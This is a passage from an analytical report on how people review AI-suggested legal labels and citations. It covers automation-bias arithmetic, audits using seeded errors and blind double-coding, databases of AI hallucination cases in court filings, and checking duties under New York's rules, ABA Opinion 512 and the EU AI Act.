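
Here p is the share of suggestions that are correct, o is the overcorrection rate and u is the undercorrection rate. The first term is the correct suggestions that reviewers leave unchanged, and the second is the wrong ones they leave unchanged. The table applies the formula to two invented offices, each with 10,000 suggestions.

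| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions (p) | 90% | 95% |
| Overcorrection rate (o) | 3% | 3% |
| Undercorrection rate (u) | 60% | 23% |
| **Acceptance rate** | **93.3%** | **93.3%** |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 600 | 115 |
| Correct suggestions changed | 270 | 285 |
| Wrong labels left in the records | 870 | 400 |

Office A ends up with more than twice as many wrong labels as the other office, even if its reviewers always choose the right code when they reject a wrong one. Its software is worse, and its reviewers catch a much smaller share of the errors. A manager who saw only the acceptance rates would think the offices were equally careful.

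Rechecking the rejections wouldn't help much. Each office rejects 670 suggestions, and 270 of those rejections (40%) are mistakes in Office A, compared with 285 (43%) in Office B. An office that asks for reasons only when staff disagree with the software, and audits those reasons, would conclude that Office B was slightly worse.

A change in the acceptance rate over time is equally ambiguous. Suppose Office A's rate rises from 93.3% to about 95.2%. Its software may have improved from 90% to 95% correct while the reviewers stayed as careful as before. Or the software may be no better, and the reviewers may now accept 78.5% of its errors instead of 60%.

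A very high acceptance rate does become informative if the office has some idea of p. Reviewers can't accept more correct suggestions than there are, so any acceptances beyond that number must be errors. This gives a minimum for the undercorrection rate:

u ≥ (acceptance − p) ÷ (1 − p)

Polish clerks accepted about 99% of profiles. If 90% of the profiles were right, the clerks must have accepted at least nine-tenths of the wrong ones. If 95% were right, they accepted at least four-fifths. They could have been catching most of the errors only if about 99% of the profiles were right. That accuracy seems unlikely given how many job centres wanted the system changed, although staff may have objected to the profiles' consequences rather than to how the software assigned them.

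### Seeded errors

An auditor could tell Office A from Office B by planting wrong suggestions among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers accept. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. With enough planted errors, Office A should accept about 60% of them and Office B about 23%.

The number needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. If reviewers accept a share u of n seeded errors, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

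1.96 × √(u(1 − u) ÷ n)

| Seeded errors | Office A's result | Office B's result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% ± 21 points | 23% ± 18 points |
| 50 | 60% ± 14 points | 23% ± 12 points |
| 100 | 60% ± 10 points | 23% ± 8 points |
| 200 | 60% ± 7 points | 23% ± 6 points |

With 20 seeded errors, the two offices' ranges would overlap. Fifty are enough to separate these offices because their results are far apart, and about 100 give a usable estimate for a single office. Going from 100 to 200 improves the estimate by only two or three points, so the extra work is rarely worth it.

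These numbers apply to each kind of error separately. An audit with 95 invented codes and five real codes that don't fit would mostly measure how well reviewers look up codes. An office with an enforced list can leave out the invented codes and use all its seeded errors to test relevance. To test for omissions, the office would remove a correct label from the suggestions and see whether anyone adds it back.

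The margin of error also depends on how many people review the seeded errors. If five people review 20 each and the office wants to predict how future staff would do, the true margin is wider than the table shows, because one unusually careless person affects 20 results. Twenty people reviewing five each would give a better estimate. This problem largely disappears if the five people are the whole staff and the office only wants to know how they are doing now.

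Making planted errors realistic is harder than doing the arithmetic. An eviction code planted in the file of a client who wants a divorce would fool hardly anyone, so the test would overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. The best source is the software's own past mistakes, copied into similar files. The planted errors must also be rare enough not to put reviewers on guard. An office with 1,000 suggestions a month, of which 100 are already wrong, could add ten and raise the error rate from 10% to about 11%. It would then need ten months to plant 100 errors. Planting all 100 in one month would nearly double the error rate, and reviewers who noticed would probably start checking more than they normally do.

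Someone must also correct each seeded label before it affects a client. Otherwise, a seeded code could send a tenant to the wrong lawyer two days before a court deadline, which is the harm the audit is meant to prevent. Using copies of closed files avoids this risk, provided reviewers can't tell them from live ones. Staff should know that the office uses seeded errors, but not where they are, since secret tests could easily leave them feeling tricked. Knowing about the errors may make staff more careful, so their audit results will probably be somewhat better than their ordinary work.

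Seeding measures u, but not p or o. Office A could put its measured u of 60% and its acceptance rate of 93.3% into the formula, but it would still have to guess the overcorrection rate, o. If it guessed 1%, it would conclude that its software was right 85% of the time, and if it guessed 5%, 95% of the time. The office needs another way to find out how often the software is right.

### Blind double-coding

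In blind double-coding, a second person labels a random sample of cases from the files without seeing the software's suggestion or the first reviewer's decision. A third person settles disagreements without knowing where each label came from. Statistical offices have long used this kind of independent verification, but here it also tests the software. Comparing the settled labels with the suggestions gives p, and comparing them with the reviewers' decisions gives o and u.

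A 2018 order on document searches in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case in Illinois, required an expert to recode a sample of documents without being told the earlier coding. The sample included documents that software had excluded from human review, so the test covered relevant documents that had been missed as well as wrong codes.

If Office A double-coded 400 cases, it would expect about 360 correct suggestions and 40 wrong ones. Its estimate of p would be 90%, give or take 3 points, and its estimate of o would be 3%, give or take about 2. But its estimate of u would be based on only the 40 wrong suggestions and could be off by 15 points. Office B would find only about 20 wrong suggestions in 400 cases, and would have to double-code 2,000 cases to find 100.

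The two methods are therefore useful together. Double-coding shows how good the software is and how often reviewers spoil its correct suggestions. Seeding adds enough errors to show how many the reviewers catch. Research assistants took 14 minutes a case on the Los Angeles court files. At that rate, double-coding 400 cases would take about 94 hours, and 2,000 cases about 470 hours, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements.

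A small legal aid office may not have 94 hours to spare. It could double-code 100 cases and accept a margin of about 6 points on p, enough to tell whether the software is right about 90% of the time or only 75%. It could spread the work over a year by sending every tenth or twentieth case to a second person, which would also show which codes people confuse.

Blind coding is only as reliable as the people who do it. On codes where experts often disagree, the third person's decision may be one of several defensible answers. The office should count those cases separately. Otherwise it will blame the software or the reviewer for disagreements that result from ambiguity in the code list.

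### Published evaluations in the United Kingdom

Few justice systems publish anything that would allow such calculations. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, written for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, Sargeant (2026) identified 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system. Only seven had a public evaluation, one had an evaluation under way, and 37 had none. Of the 27 tools in live use, 22 had none.

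Government bodies conducted three of the seven evaluations, all of government tools. Three others were academic, and a vendor commissioned the last. Many of the remaining tools had only performance claims from their makers, without a published method. The count includes transcription and scheduling software as well as tools that suggest labels, so it is a better guide to publishing practices in general than to those for classification tools. Some organisations may also have tested their tools privately, which can help them but not other offices considering the same software.

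Developers described 17 of the 45 tools as involving human review of the output and 10 as not involving it. For the other 18, it was unclear. Sargeant treats these descriptions as statements about design rather than evidence of what people do, and found no UK evaluation of whether human oversight was effective. Human oversight is nevertheless the main safeguard in policy and judicial guidance.

Existing evaluations rely heavily on users' own reports of time saved and satisfaction. Such reports can mislead, since the clinicians studied by Levy and colleagues didn't seem to notice that they were missing more. Staff at Office A could rate the software favourably even if 60% of its errors passed review.

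Caddy drafts answers for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice. Its developers built in a randomised trial that sent each query either to Caddy or, as before, to a human supervisor. The design was good, but outsiders can't assess the outcome because the developers published only headline results in a blog post, without the sample size, the method of analysis or the limitations. They mentioned problems with the trial and promised a follow-up, which had not appeared when Sargeant was writing. The one evaluation in progress, a randomised trial of a housing advice chatbot in London, should have results in spring 2027. Its users are members of the public seeking help with their own housing, so it won't show whether trained staff review software's suggestions well.

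## Court reports, surveys and the duty to check

Few offices publish their legal software's mistakes, but courts regularly describe the AI errors they find in filings. Such a decision proves that a mistake got past at least one person who should have checked, and the court often explains how. It can't show how common the mistake is, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many errors no one noticed. The decisions also concern citations in legal arguments, and errors in those are only a rough guide to errors in case-file labels.

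### The count in Charlotin's database

The best-known collection of these decisions is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin started in 2025. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on false material from generative AI. It is not meant to cover every fake citation.

The total was 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. About 1,390 of those cases date from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. But the quarterly figures fell during the year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. Some of it may also be because decisions can take time to reach the database, which would affect the latest quarter most.

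The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, examined the 1,492 American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. The count is also incomplete. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while the research services Lexis and Westlaw had attached warnings about suspected AI citations to 889 and 797 cases respectively.

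The database sorts errors by type. "Fabricated" material and false quotations from real cases fail an existence check. A "misrepresented" authority exists, but the filing describes it inaccurately, so finding the error takes something close to a relevance check. In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Burton counted the types in 342 American entries up to October 2025. Fabricated cases or citations appeared in 91%, and nearly 10% had all three types of error.

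The table shows the types recorded in 50 consecutive entries, dated 19 to 29 May 2026, from Charlotin's database. An entry can have several types, and two had none recorded.

| Type of error | Entries containing it | Entries with no other type |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated material | 42 | 12 |
| Misrepresented authority | 28 | 1 |
| False quotation | 14 | 4 |

Fabrication still dominates, though a federal appeals court said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law, as Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. The 50 May entries are too few to confirm or refute this. Fabricated material appears in 84% of them, and the difference from 91% could easily be chance.

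### A corrected brief that still had six errors

A May 2025 decision in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in a federal court in California, shows how a partial check can leave most of the errors in place. A lawyer for the policyholder used three AI products (CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini) to outline a brief about which documents State Farm had to disclose. The lawyer sent the outline to colleagues at a second firm, who worked it into the brief. Nobody at either firm seems to have checked the citations before filing.

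The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle part of the case. Wilner found the argument persuasive enough to look up the authorities, and could not find two of them. When he asked the second firm about those two, it thanked him, removed them and filed a corrected brief, which still contained at least six AI-generated errors. The lawyers disclosed how they had prepared the outline only after Wilner demanded sworn explanations.

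About nine of the original 27 citations were wrong in some way, at least two of the cited cases didn't exist, and several quotations were false. Wilner struck out the briefs, refused the disclosure the policyholder wanted, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 towards the other side's costs. This was the largest penalty among the entries Burton examined, though Vaquill reports that penalties in an Oregon case have since exceeded $110,000.

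The firm had an unusually strong reason to check all its citations, because the person deciding the dispute had just questioned two of them. It corrected those two and left the rest. Under the cost-benefit rule, discovering two invented cases should have sharply raised the firm's estimate of q, the chance that any other citation was faulty. Either that estimate did not rise, or the lawyers treated Wilner's question as a complete list of the errors. A checker that flags only some labels could similarly lead reviewers to assume the others are correct.

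Other lawyers have corrected only the errors that a simple lookup can expose. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer learned that a brief contained false quotations from real cases. The lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the cases decided, and the court imposed a $2,500 penalty. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In the Oregon case, according to Vaquill, the lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported, and the court called this a cover-up.

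These are a few striking failures, and nobody reports the successful corrections. The failures still show that training and an explicit warning do not always make a lawyer open the cited decision.

### Errors that nobody can easily prove

Judges and opponents can agree that a cited case doesn't exist without knowing much about the dispute. Courts are less likely to notice when a real case doesn't support the argument it is cited for. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that searching a citation database won't reveal this kind of error.

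Even a small difference in how often courts notice each kind of error can distort the totals, and a large difference can make the rarer kind look more common. Suppose filings contain 1,000 bad citations, of which 200 are invented and 800 are real but unsuitable. If courts notice and report half of the invented citations but only 5% of the unsuitable ones, the reports will contain 100 invented citations and 40 unsuitable ones. Invented citations would then make up 71% of the reported errors but only 20% of the actual errors.

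The May entries give some support to this explanation. If courts rarely notice misrepresentation unless something else has made them suspicious, misrepresentation should seldom appear alone. Only 1 of the 28 entries with a misrepresented authority had no other type of error, and 26 also had fabricated material. Fabrications and false quotations, which a search can expose, were each the only type of error in 29% of the entries that contained them.

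The same pattern would arise if careless use of AI tended to produce several kinds of error at once, so the entries don't prove that courts overlook misrepresentation. The database also includes only cases linked to AI, which contributes to the pattern. An invented case immediately suggests AI, but lawyers misdescribed real cases long before AI existed, so a court that finds another example has little reason to blame a chatbot. If it doesn't, the case won't be in the database.

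None of the 50 entries recorded an overturned authority, although the database has a category for it. AI-assisted filings in those 11 days probably cited some overruled cases, since software can easily miss a change in the law. Courts probably either didn't notice or treated the mistake as ordinary bad research.

Another entry suggests that courts may miss some errors. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a man representing himself without establishing whether his brief contained any false material. Charlotin ran the brief through an automated checker, which found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations, but the entry's error column lists only one fabricated case. Charlotin developed the checker, and tests of similar software found many false alarms, so a lawyer would need to confirm its results. Having experts check a random sample of filings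 for both kinds of error would give a much better estimate than any number of additional court decisions.

Wrong labels in a case file are even less likely to be exposed. An opponent gains by finding mistakes in a brief, and a judge may read the authorities it cites. When a paralegal accepts code 63, private tenancy, for a tenant in subsidised housing, the landlord's lawyer never sees the code, and the tenant may not know about it. If the case goes badly, the file will still show the private tenancy code as reviewed. The small number of reported failures involving labels is therefore not evidence that reviewers catch wrong labels.

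### What people say about their own checking

Surveys can reach people whose mistakes never led to a court decision, but they depend on honest and accurate answers. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 380 Indian law students rated from 1 to 5 how often they compared AI-generated citations with verified law reports. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered any.

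The survey used a convenience sample of volunteers, so its averages may not represent Indian law students in general. The students may also have overstated how much they check. More than four-fifths knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt proceedings, and people seldom like to admit neglecting a precaution they know is important. The survey did not record what the students did. The experiment by Kim and colleagues did log participants' clicks, and most participants never opened a source.

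The wording also means that a student who looks up every case in the law reports only to confirm that it exists could truthfully claim to check every time. That score would measure existence checks but not relevance checks.

The same study found that the software's answers most needed checking for relevance. Its researchers gave three AI services 60 problems in Indian contract law. On two groups of basic topics, the services were right 80% to 100% of the time. On ten problems mostly about a remedy that Parliament had changed in 2018, ChatGPT got 70% right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. The researchers suspect that the services gave too much weight to the many judgments from before the change. Ten problems are too few to rank the services. A student who checked only that an old judgment existed would not have discovered that the law had since changed.

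A more useful survey would take one recent suggestion and ask whether the reviewer opened the file, which page they read, and what would have made them reject the label. If the office's software also kept a log, researchers could compare the answers with it. Surveys like the one of Indian students can measure facts such as training fairly well, since people have less reason to misremember them. In that survey, 71.1% of the students had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

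### What the rules require

Courts and professional bodies have responded mainly by telling people to check. In March 2026, New York's court system adopted Part 161 of its rules, effective 1 June, which contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that under this model rule, anyone using AI must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, carefully review the filing, and independently ensure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Signing the document certifies that the review took place. The rule applies to lawyers and to people without lawyers.

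Part 161 specifies which fault to look for, whereas the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, leaves lawyers to decide how much checking is enough. It advises them to verify AI output to an extent that depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool and has a reasonable basis for relying on its results may check less.

| Rule or proposal | Existence | Relevance | Completeness |
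|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Part 161 model rule | Explicit | Only through the general duty of careful review | Not mentioned |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Depends on tool and task | Depends on tool and task | Depends on tool and task |
| Florida court rule, May 2026 | Explicit | Partly, since citations must be accurate | Not mentioned |
| Texas proposal | Explicit | Partly, since it covers fabricated holdings | Not mentioned |
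| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No specific check | No specific check | No specific check |

UNC Law Library describes the Florida rule. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes the Texas proposal, as well as a California proposal that lawyers verify that authorities exist and are accurate. Any rule that requires checking accuracy is better than one that only requires checking for fabrication, but an accurate citation can still fail to fit the client's facts.

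Most of these rules cover documents filed in court, so they don't apply when a clerk accepts a suggested code that stays in the office's own records. Opinion 512 comes closer to covering that case, because it concerns lawyers' use of AI in general. A separate interim policy for New York court employees requires AI training for the whole workforce. Under that policy, a technical division decides which tools employees may use, but Williams notes that its approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task.

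### Court classification tools under the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies only to systems the Act treats as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes software that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. A tool like the one in Los Angeles, which recommends whether a claim meets each legal requirement, would almost certainly fall into this category if a European court used it.

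A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The Act's introductory recitals give sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow procedural task, and indexing and searching files as examples of preparation. Software that suggests which chamber of France's Cour de cassation should take an appeal would therefore have a good claim to exemption, as would a program that adds search keywords to published judgments. Software that profiles individuals cannot be exempt, and a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

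A legal aid office is not a judicial authority, so its problem codes fall outside this part of the list. Another entry covers public authorities that use AI to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, and it might include some state-run schemes. Software that a private firm uses to mark documents as privileged would normally fall outside both.

The line between sorting and deciding is less clear in practice than in the Act. A housing code looks like a narrow procedural matter, but it can affect how well a lawyer defends the tenant. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's classification of a system does not depend on whether its design makes people likely to over-rely on it. A pre-filled label with one-click acceptance therefore gets no extra scrutiny for that risk.

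The Act originally applied the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A court planning to buy such a system should confirm which date is in force before assuming that the provider already has to comply.

### Review without evidence that it works

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court and the University at Buffalo, argues that all these duties assume lawyers can rely on a tool appropriately, which nobody has shown. To do so, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies mostly measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time. Without the other information, institutions have turned to procedures such as training, checklists and sign-offs.

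Williams cites a New York State Bar Association committee that acknowledged independent studies and benchmarks were not available and doubted whether people could supervise a tool they didn't understand, but still told lawyers to vet their tools for reliability and accuracy. Other documents in the same collection tell legal aid programmes, which are among the organisations least able to spare the time, to track their own error rates.

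Careful review of the output also can't reliably find omissions. Williams argues that only someone who redoes the work can find a missing authority, so a duty to review cannot be enough even in principle. The argument also applies to a missing domestic abuse code, but it is slightly too strong for labels, because a clerk can look for omitted codes by reading the intake notes, which takes less work than researching a legal question from scratch.

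Evidence is limited, but there is more of it than Williams suggests. The Los Angeles experiment measured how students handled one tool's mistakes, and statistical offices have decades of data on coders. Williams also argues that statistical methods don't suit generated documents, because each one is a single piece of writing and not a sample from a known population. That objection hardly applies to labels from a closed list, which an office can count and audit, so the evidence Williams wants may be relatively easy to gather for legal labels.

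### Proving automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier see a legal difficulty with Article 14's duty of awareness because it would be hard to prove that automation bias had affected a given decision. For many decisions, nobody can say what an unbiased person would have concluded.

The lease shows that code 63 was wrong, which makes the tenant's case easier than most in one respect. But the record of the paralegal's click doesn't show why they chose it. The paralegal may have trusted the software without reading the lease, read it and missed the subsidy, or not known that private landlords can run subsidised housing. Only the first is clearly automation bias. To establish it, a court would need to know what the paralegal would have chosen without the suggestion.

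An office could estimate how the software affects its staff as a group by comparing their results on deliberately planted errors with those of unaided reviewers. A regulator could act on that evidence, but it wouldn't prove what happened in one tenant's case.

The Act also places the duty of awareness on the company that supplies the system, although the organisations that use it control many causes of automation bias. A court decides how many minutes its staff have per file, and an agency decides whether its staff must justify a rejection. The Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, but competent people may still have too little time. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. Such standards could at least discourage designs that have performed badly in experiments,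 whereas a general warning to users might have no effect.

### The case for a duty to check

These objections don't show that courts should drop the duty. If the person filing a document doesn't check it, the work passes to opponents, clerks and judges. Liu and colleagues cite a series of decisions in which courts complained about this. The filer also knows why each case is there and which sentence is supposed to support the argument, so they should usually be able to check it faster than anyone else. A similar argument applies to labels. The intake worker who has just spoken to the tenant can correct a code more easily than the lawyer who opens the file a week later.

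A duty about the finished document is also much easier to enforce than a duty to stay aware of a bias. Under New York's model rule, a court need only find that a cited case doesn't exist and that a particular person signed the filing. It doesn't have to decide whether the signer was hurried, ignorant or too trusting. However, as with sanctions for fabrication, enforcement will concentrate on faults that are easy to prove.

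The duty to check is also hardest on people who represent themselves. They make up most of the American entries in the database, often have no access to commercial legal databases, and may not know that AI can invent cases. Liu and colleagues argue that free access to court records and automated checking would help them more than sanctions, which courts impose after the damage is done.

It is not known whether such duties reduce errors. The fall in reported cases during 2026 coincided with both new rules and better models, and it began before New York's rule took effect. New York could provide a better test, because each judge decides whether to adopt the model rule. Researchers could randomly sample filings submitted to judges who have adopted the rule and judges who haven't, and check them for both invented and misdescribed authorities. Judges who have seen many bad filings may be more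 likely to adopt the rule, so the comparison would also need figures from before June 2026. If invented cases fell but misdescribed ones didn't, the rule would have improved only the check it specifies.

Opinion 512 offers a different incentive by allowing lawyers who have tested a tool to check its output less. An office that had measured its software's errors on each code could have staff check the codes that were almost always right quickly and spend the time saved on pairs such as 61 and 63. Without those measurements, it would have no sound basis for deciding which codes need less checking.
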